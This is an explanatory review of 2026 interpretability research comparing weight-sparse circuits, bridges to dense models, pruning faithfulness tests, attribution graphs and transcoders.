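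Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did include this kind of comparison in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, for a different method that splits a dense model's weight matrices into sparse parts. They edited one weight matrix in GPT-2 Small to favour "down" over "left" after the words "The opposite of up is", and measured how much each edit disturbed the answers to seven unrelated prompts. For the same effect, an edit based on one of their sparse units caused less disturbance than one based on a random unit or a standard fine-tuning method. An edit based directly on the dense model's activation for that prompt caused even less disturbance. That edit had the advantage of being tailored to the prompt, but the result shows why bridges need this kind of comparison.

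A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict something about the dense model that steering does not guarantee. Researchers could remove the directions that correspond to the circuit from the dense model and see whether it loses the ability, or find inputs on which the circuit fails and check whether the dense model fails in the same way. The bracket circuit did predict errors that dense models share, but that test didn't use bridges.

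### Studying superposition with coupled models

Gao and colleagues suggest that a bridged pair could help researchers study dense models' superposition and interference weights, the misleading connections between features that share channels. In a Transformer Circuits Thread note, Turner and colleagues demonstrate such a connection in a trained transformer and report that weights of every size include both helpful and harmful ones. A researcher who reads only the largest weights can therefore miss an important circuit and be misled by useless connections. A sparse model bridged to the dense one might provide an independent list of the connections the computation needs.

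Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made a related comparison without bridges. They trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active for any token. This model has sparse activations but dense weights. They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers.

Each sparse neuron mainly influenced about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles, including one that helped predict words for body parts and another that helped predict expressions of time. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights. The similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

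The superposition hypothesis predicts this result, but the design made it likely because a dense layer trained to imitate a sparse one has to fit the sparse layer's functions into fewer neurons. Bridges would be a better test in principle, since they would start from an ordinary dense model that has no sparse original to imitate. However, the sparse partner would still be only one of many possible ways to break the dense model down.

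### Bridging only the behaviour that matters

The other proposal, mentioned earlier, is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model only on text that involves a behaviour such as deception or refusal. This could take much less compute than training a sparse model to match the frontier model on all text. Gao and colleagues think the result could be valuable for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting.

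Gao returned to the idea in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and guessed in a footnote that extending the team's techniques to existing models would be tractable. Gao also mentions the alternative of making only part of a network sparse and confining a behaviour to that part by gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data.

Deception may be a broader task than closing a quotation. To deceive someone, a model has to keep track of what is true, what the other person believes and what it is trying to achieve, so its sparse partner might need much of the same general ability. The design also needs a bridge before every block, so a frontier model with 100 layers would need 200 bridges and 400 different single-switch passes, many of which would run large parts of the frontier model.

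A safety case would also have to cover situations missing from the training text, where none of the three losses keeps the two models in agreement. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay raised the related possibility that researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the data but no single explanation for all of it. A collection of narrow bridged models could have this problem even if each one worked well.

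### Later work on bridges and other sparse stand-ins

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a further test of bridges. Gao and colleagues presented their paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026, and its abstract still called the results on dense models "preliminary".

Jacob Drori released open code for training bridges alongside *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication of OpenAI's main results. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories, with bridges to a dense model, but none of the reported results used the bridges. Drori called including them a bad choice because they added complexity for no benefit. A similar model, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with bridges to Drori's dense model but no published results. It has 1,024 residual channels, eight times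 as many as the dense model, and one in 64 of its weights is nonzero.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) offers some indirect support for tying sparse features closely to a dense model. Its method links the sparse features of one layer to those of the next by translating the first set back into the dense model's activations, then encoding these as features of the next layer. In tests on eight models, a direct map between the two sets of features easily produced a small number of strong connections, but this was not enough to match the dense model's activations and preserve its output. Simple-looking connections are therefore weak evidence about a dense model unless something ties them to what the model computes.

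Another option is to make the sparse stand-in from the dense model itself. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two existing models, GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, while penalising each link that attention makes between tokens. They kept the rise in loss small, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. Fewer than 0.5% of the links remained. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

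That model is far larger than any OpenAI has bridged, although only its attention links are sparse and its weights stay dense. It also illustrates the problem that bridges are meant to solve. The new models started from the old models' weights and predict text almost as well, but they do the same tasks with much smaller circuits, so those circuits cannot fully describe how the original models worked.

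Yan and colleagues stay closer to the original weights. They approximate each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A · B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices this way. The accumulated errors raised the loss to 3.90, but adjusting the remaining nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45.

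The factorised model needed 20.6 million training tokens, against 2.9 billion for the sparse model, although it also built on GPT-2's original training. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were roughly the same size. On the other two, switching off the circuit harmed the factorised model's performance but did little or no harm to the sparse model's.

The comparison does not show how the method would perform against OpenAI's models, because only about 68% of the weights in Yan and colleagues' sparse model were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest, and they left out the limit on activations. At such moderate sparsity, perhaps neither of the models they compared has circuits that a person could read from start to finish. But factorising the weights avoids the need for a separate sparse model and a bridge back to the dense one.

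## Tests of faithfulness in 2026, and the comparison with analysing dense models

A circuit can be small and easy to read but still misrepresent the model it came from. Jacob Drori's February 2026 replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, presents evidence that this happens in weight-sparse models. Drori did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, mentored by Nick Turner and Jeff Wu.

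### Drori's replication

Drori compared one dense and three sparse versions of the two-layer story models, each trained on 2 billion tokens. In the sparsest, one weight in 500 was nonzero. Drori then pruned the models on three language tasks, following OpenAI's method closely. The first task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The second named two people, and the pronoun had to match the first, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The third was to end a short sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

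On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. This broadly confirms OpenAI's main result, although Drori's models differed in their number of nonzero weights. The circuits also looked readable. In the task with two people, an attention head attended mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name appears, and passed on a signal for that person's gender.

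### Four warning signs

Drori then changed the pronoun task into a nonsense one, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes. Drori found the difference somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is very few for a behaviour the model does not have. Earlier studies had found something similar in image models, where switching off the right parts of a network with random weights could make it perform well.

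Pruning also removed an important step from a mechanism the full model uses. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only value channels that are strongly active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens, so an average over the whole prompt mostly carries information about the name. Someone who saw only this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name.

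Some nodes changed their role altogether. One was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict which of the two it was. A node's activation depends on the nodes that feed it, so switching most of those off can change what it means.

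The last sign was that many of the pruned circuits failed on new inputs. For the task with two people, Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two had opposite genders. On such prompts, a model can find the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The two rules differ on same-gender prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where the first gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on same-gender prompts, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

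Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and rescaling it to a standard size before the final prediction amplifies whatever remains, so a few nodes can have an effect that originally took many. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they handled same-gender prompts better in one model but worse in another. OpenAI's procedure includes a related adjustment that refits the scale and offset of the pruned model's outputs. Gao and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

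### How far this applies to OpenAI's circuits

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI fixes them at their average activation. Drori chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits, which surprised one commenter, who had generally found that it gave larger ones. Drori later thought that using the average might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for simple pronoun matching would have needed about 100 more nodes.

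Drori's numbers therefore do not apply directly to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's bracket circuit also correctly predicted the full model's mistakes on unusual inputs, which is the kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from automatic pruning across all the tasks, so Drori's criticism is more likely to apply to it.

Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a test that other researchers proposed in 2022. Causal scrubbing requires that two activations of a node be interchangeable if they have the same meaning under the explanation, and that changing a supposedly irrelevant node to any value it takes on ordinary text leave the result unaffected. OpenAI's circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second requirement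 because it tries only one value, and early experiments suggested that the full version was much harder to satisfy.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a network into an unnatural state should hurt its performance much more often than it helps. They also found mean ablation better than activation patching, which swaps in activations from a paired prompt. When both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, patching cannot detect the part of the circuit that copies the name.

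The nonsense task exposes a weakness in this defence. Most ways of switching off nodes may do harm, but pruning searches for the ones that help. A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar effects in other work, argued that ablating many nodes in a large network can produce almost any result. The search can choose nodes that matter to the computation but whose removal has effects that cancel out. The commenter expected this with both zero and mean ablation.

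The commenter's remedy was to add an adversary. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an optimiser searches the other nodes for the combination whose removal does the most damage. If those nodes are irrelevant, the circuit should still work whichever combination is removed. The optimiser must use the same combination for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each example.

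Drori concluded that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Drori proposed finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Drori tried one measure, the share of a model's 20 most important nodes that appear in the circuit, and every circuit examined scored poorly. However, many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations in their normal range, so Drori did not fully trust the measure. Better pruning would probably enlarge the circuits of both sparse and dense models, and the 16-fold ratio could rise or fall.

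### How attribution graphs explain a dense model

OpenAI describes its work as "a promising complement to post-hoc analysis of dense networks", meaning the study of models after ordinary training. One prominent post-hoc method is the attribution graph, a map of how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In simplified notation:

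aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ · xₖ)

ŷₙ = D₁→ₙ · a₁ + D₂→ₙ · a₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙ · aₙ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, aₖ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷₙ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer n. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the error in ŷ plus a penalty for active features.

The researchers then substitute the features for the MLPs. In an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which excluded those the original model got wrong or found easy. To study a single prompt, they remove the remaining mismatch by adding the transcoder's errors back as separate "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their original values. The output then matches exactly, and the connections between features become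 linear:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, so a researcher can trace a prediction backwards. For example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote those words' first letters in the right positions, and these activate a feature for "DAG". Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

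### What the graphs leave out

Gao and colleagues criticise attribution graphs for not fully explaining attention. Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some graphs essentially useless. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", their graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that an attention head picked out that token because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows why the model writes "B" once it has found the right option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

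OpenAI's quote-closing circuit is strong on this point because it shows which signal leads the attention head to the opening quote. Later work on attribution graphs has made some progress by scoring the interactions between queries and keys. Gao and colleagues reply that the results are rarely simple, because models spread the computation over many heads.

Their other criticism is that attribution graphs are clean only for individual prompts, while a sparse circuit covers a whole task. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could give a general map, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to understand. Two-digit addition was an exception. When they kept only the features active on such problems, most connections made sense, such as one from a "6 + 9" feature to a feature for numbers ending in 5.

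### Whether transcoders are faithful

A transcoder can copy a model's outputs without copying its mechanism, as a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread showed with a toy model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the real model. The estimated influence of one feature on another correlated well (0.72) with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original model and in the frozen version that the graph describes, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably in later layers. Error nodes can also hide important parts of the computation. On a disguised request for malicious software, almost every node for the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

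*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies a more systematic problem. Its researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second checks that both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating a single second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from inputs to answers, so a graph based on them would show one step where the network takes two.

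The penalty for active features encourages this. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, which grows only with the square root of the number of layers it writes to. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs roughly twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. Training therefore favours early features that skip the intermediate steps.

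In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders, which each imitate only their own layer, showed no such imbalance. The two kinds also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, recalls the word "sell" in a standard software licence. The single-layer version indicated that the model relied heavily on general features for lists of verbs, while the cross-layer version indicated pure memorisation. Nobody knows which explanation is right.

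Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a behaviour whose mechanism was already largely known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small favours years after 11, and earlier work had identified neurons that produce this preference. Using a transcoder, Goodfire found relevant features without the earlier study's laborious experiments, but the resulting account of the mechanism was less clean. Some features looked like special cases, including one that affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, and averaging over many might have given a clearer result.

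How much such failures matter depends on what faithfulness means. One commenter on the transcoder study cared only about errors that lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange, who worked on the study, thought faithfulness required more, because two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods, and an account of one would not explain the other. Drori's same-gender failures are evidence that the pruned circuits are unfaithful on either view, but the missing attention pattern is clearly such evidence only on Lange's.

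Drori expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, because pruning the graphs does not directly optimise the model's final loss, but wanted someone to check. No study here compares the two methods on the same behaviour, so the evidence doesn't establish which is more faithful. Both can go wrong because they reward compact descriptions.

### Model size and cost

Attribution graphs can handle much larger models. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model, and a companion paper used them to study planning, refusals and hallucinations. OpenAI has shown readable circuits only in small models trained for the purpose. However, the graphs lose detail at scale. The largest transcoder's reconstruction error was about 22% on Haiku and about 11.5% on the 18-layer model.

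Training a transcoder takes considerable compute, but researchers can then use it on any number of prompts without changing the language model. Sparse training requires a new language model that takes far more compute, and its circuits describe only that model unless a bridge can connect them to an existing one.

### Finding sparse circuits without retraining

Researchers may not need a transcoder. In the 2026 conference paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. For questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state capital, they found small groups of neurons for individual steps and could change the answer by steering them.

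This weakens the case for sparse training. But each neuron in a dense model has so many connections that a short list of important neurons doesn't let someone read the circuit from the weights. The commenter who proposed adversarial ablations also suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons might have the same problem as Drori's circuits.

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. These add up to the original weights, and only a few should be needed for any one input. Yan and colleagues compared a recent version, called VPD, with their own method of splitting a weight matrix into two sparse ones. The original VPD did not imitate a GPT-2 matrix accurately enough to compare circuits fairly. A modified version did, but it needed more connections than Yan and colleagues' method for the same effect on a task.

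Yan and colleagues' method also needed fewer connections than the trained alternatives on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. To find out why, they tried splitting a GPT-2 matrix exactly into two dense matrices, and the resulting circuits needed more connections. The advantage therefore came from sparse connections, not just from splitting the matrix. This supports OpenAI's view that sparse connections make circuits smaller, but suggests that researchers could add them after training. The evidence is limited because Yan and colleagues have not tried a full replacement on any model larger than GPT-2 Small. They also warn that the same matrix can be split in different ways, which may produce different circuits.

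Anthropic's study of interference weights is less encouraging for post-hoc methods. Turner and colleagues took a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and calculated all of the direct connections, about 331 million, between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output was an interference weight favouring "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

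Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But keeping only 1%, roughly as many connections as the original model had weights, made performance much worse. Measurements on a random sample suggested that tens of millions of connections were helpful, far too many for anyone to read.

Turner and colleagues think a better choice of features would help more than a better way of filtering connections. Their result gives sparse training some support, because removing the useless connections from this dense model did not leave a sparse one. But a different set of features might still reveal one, and the study covers only one very small model.
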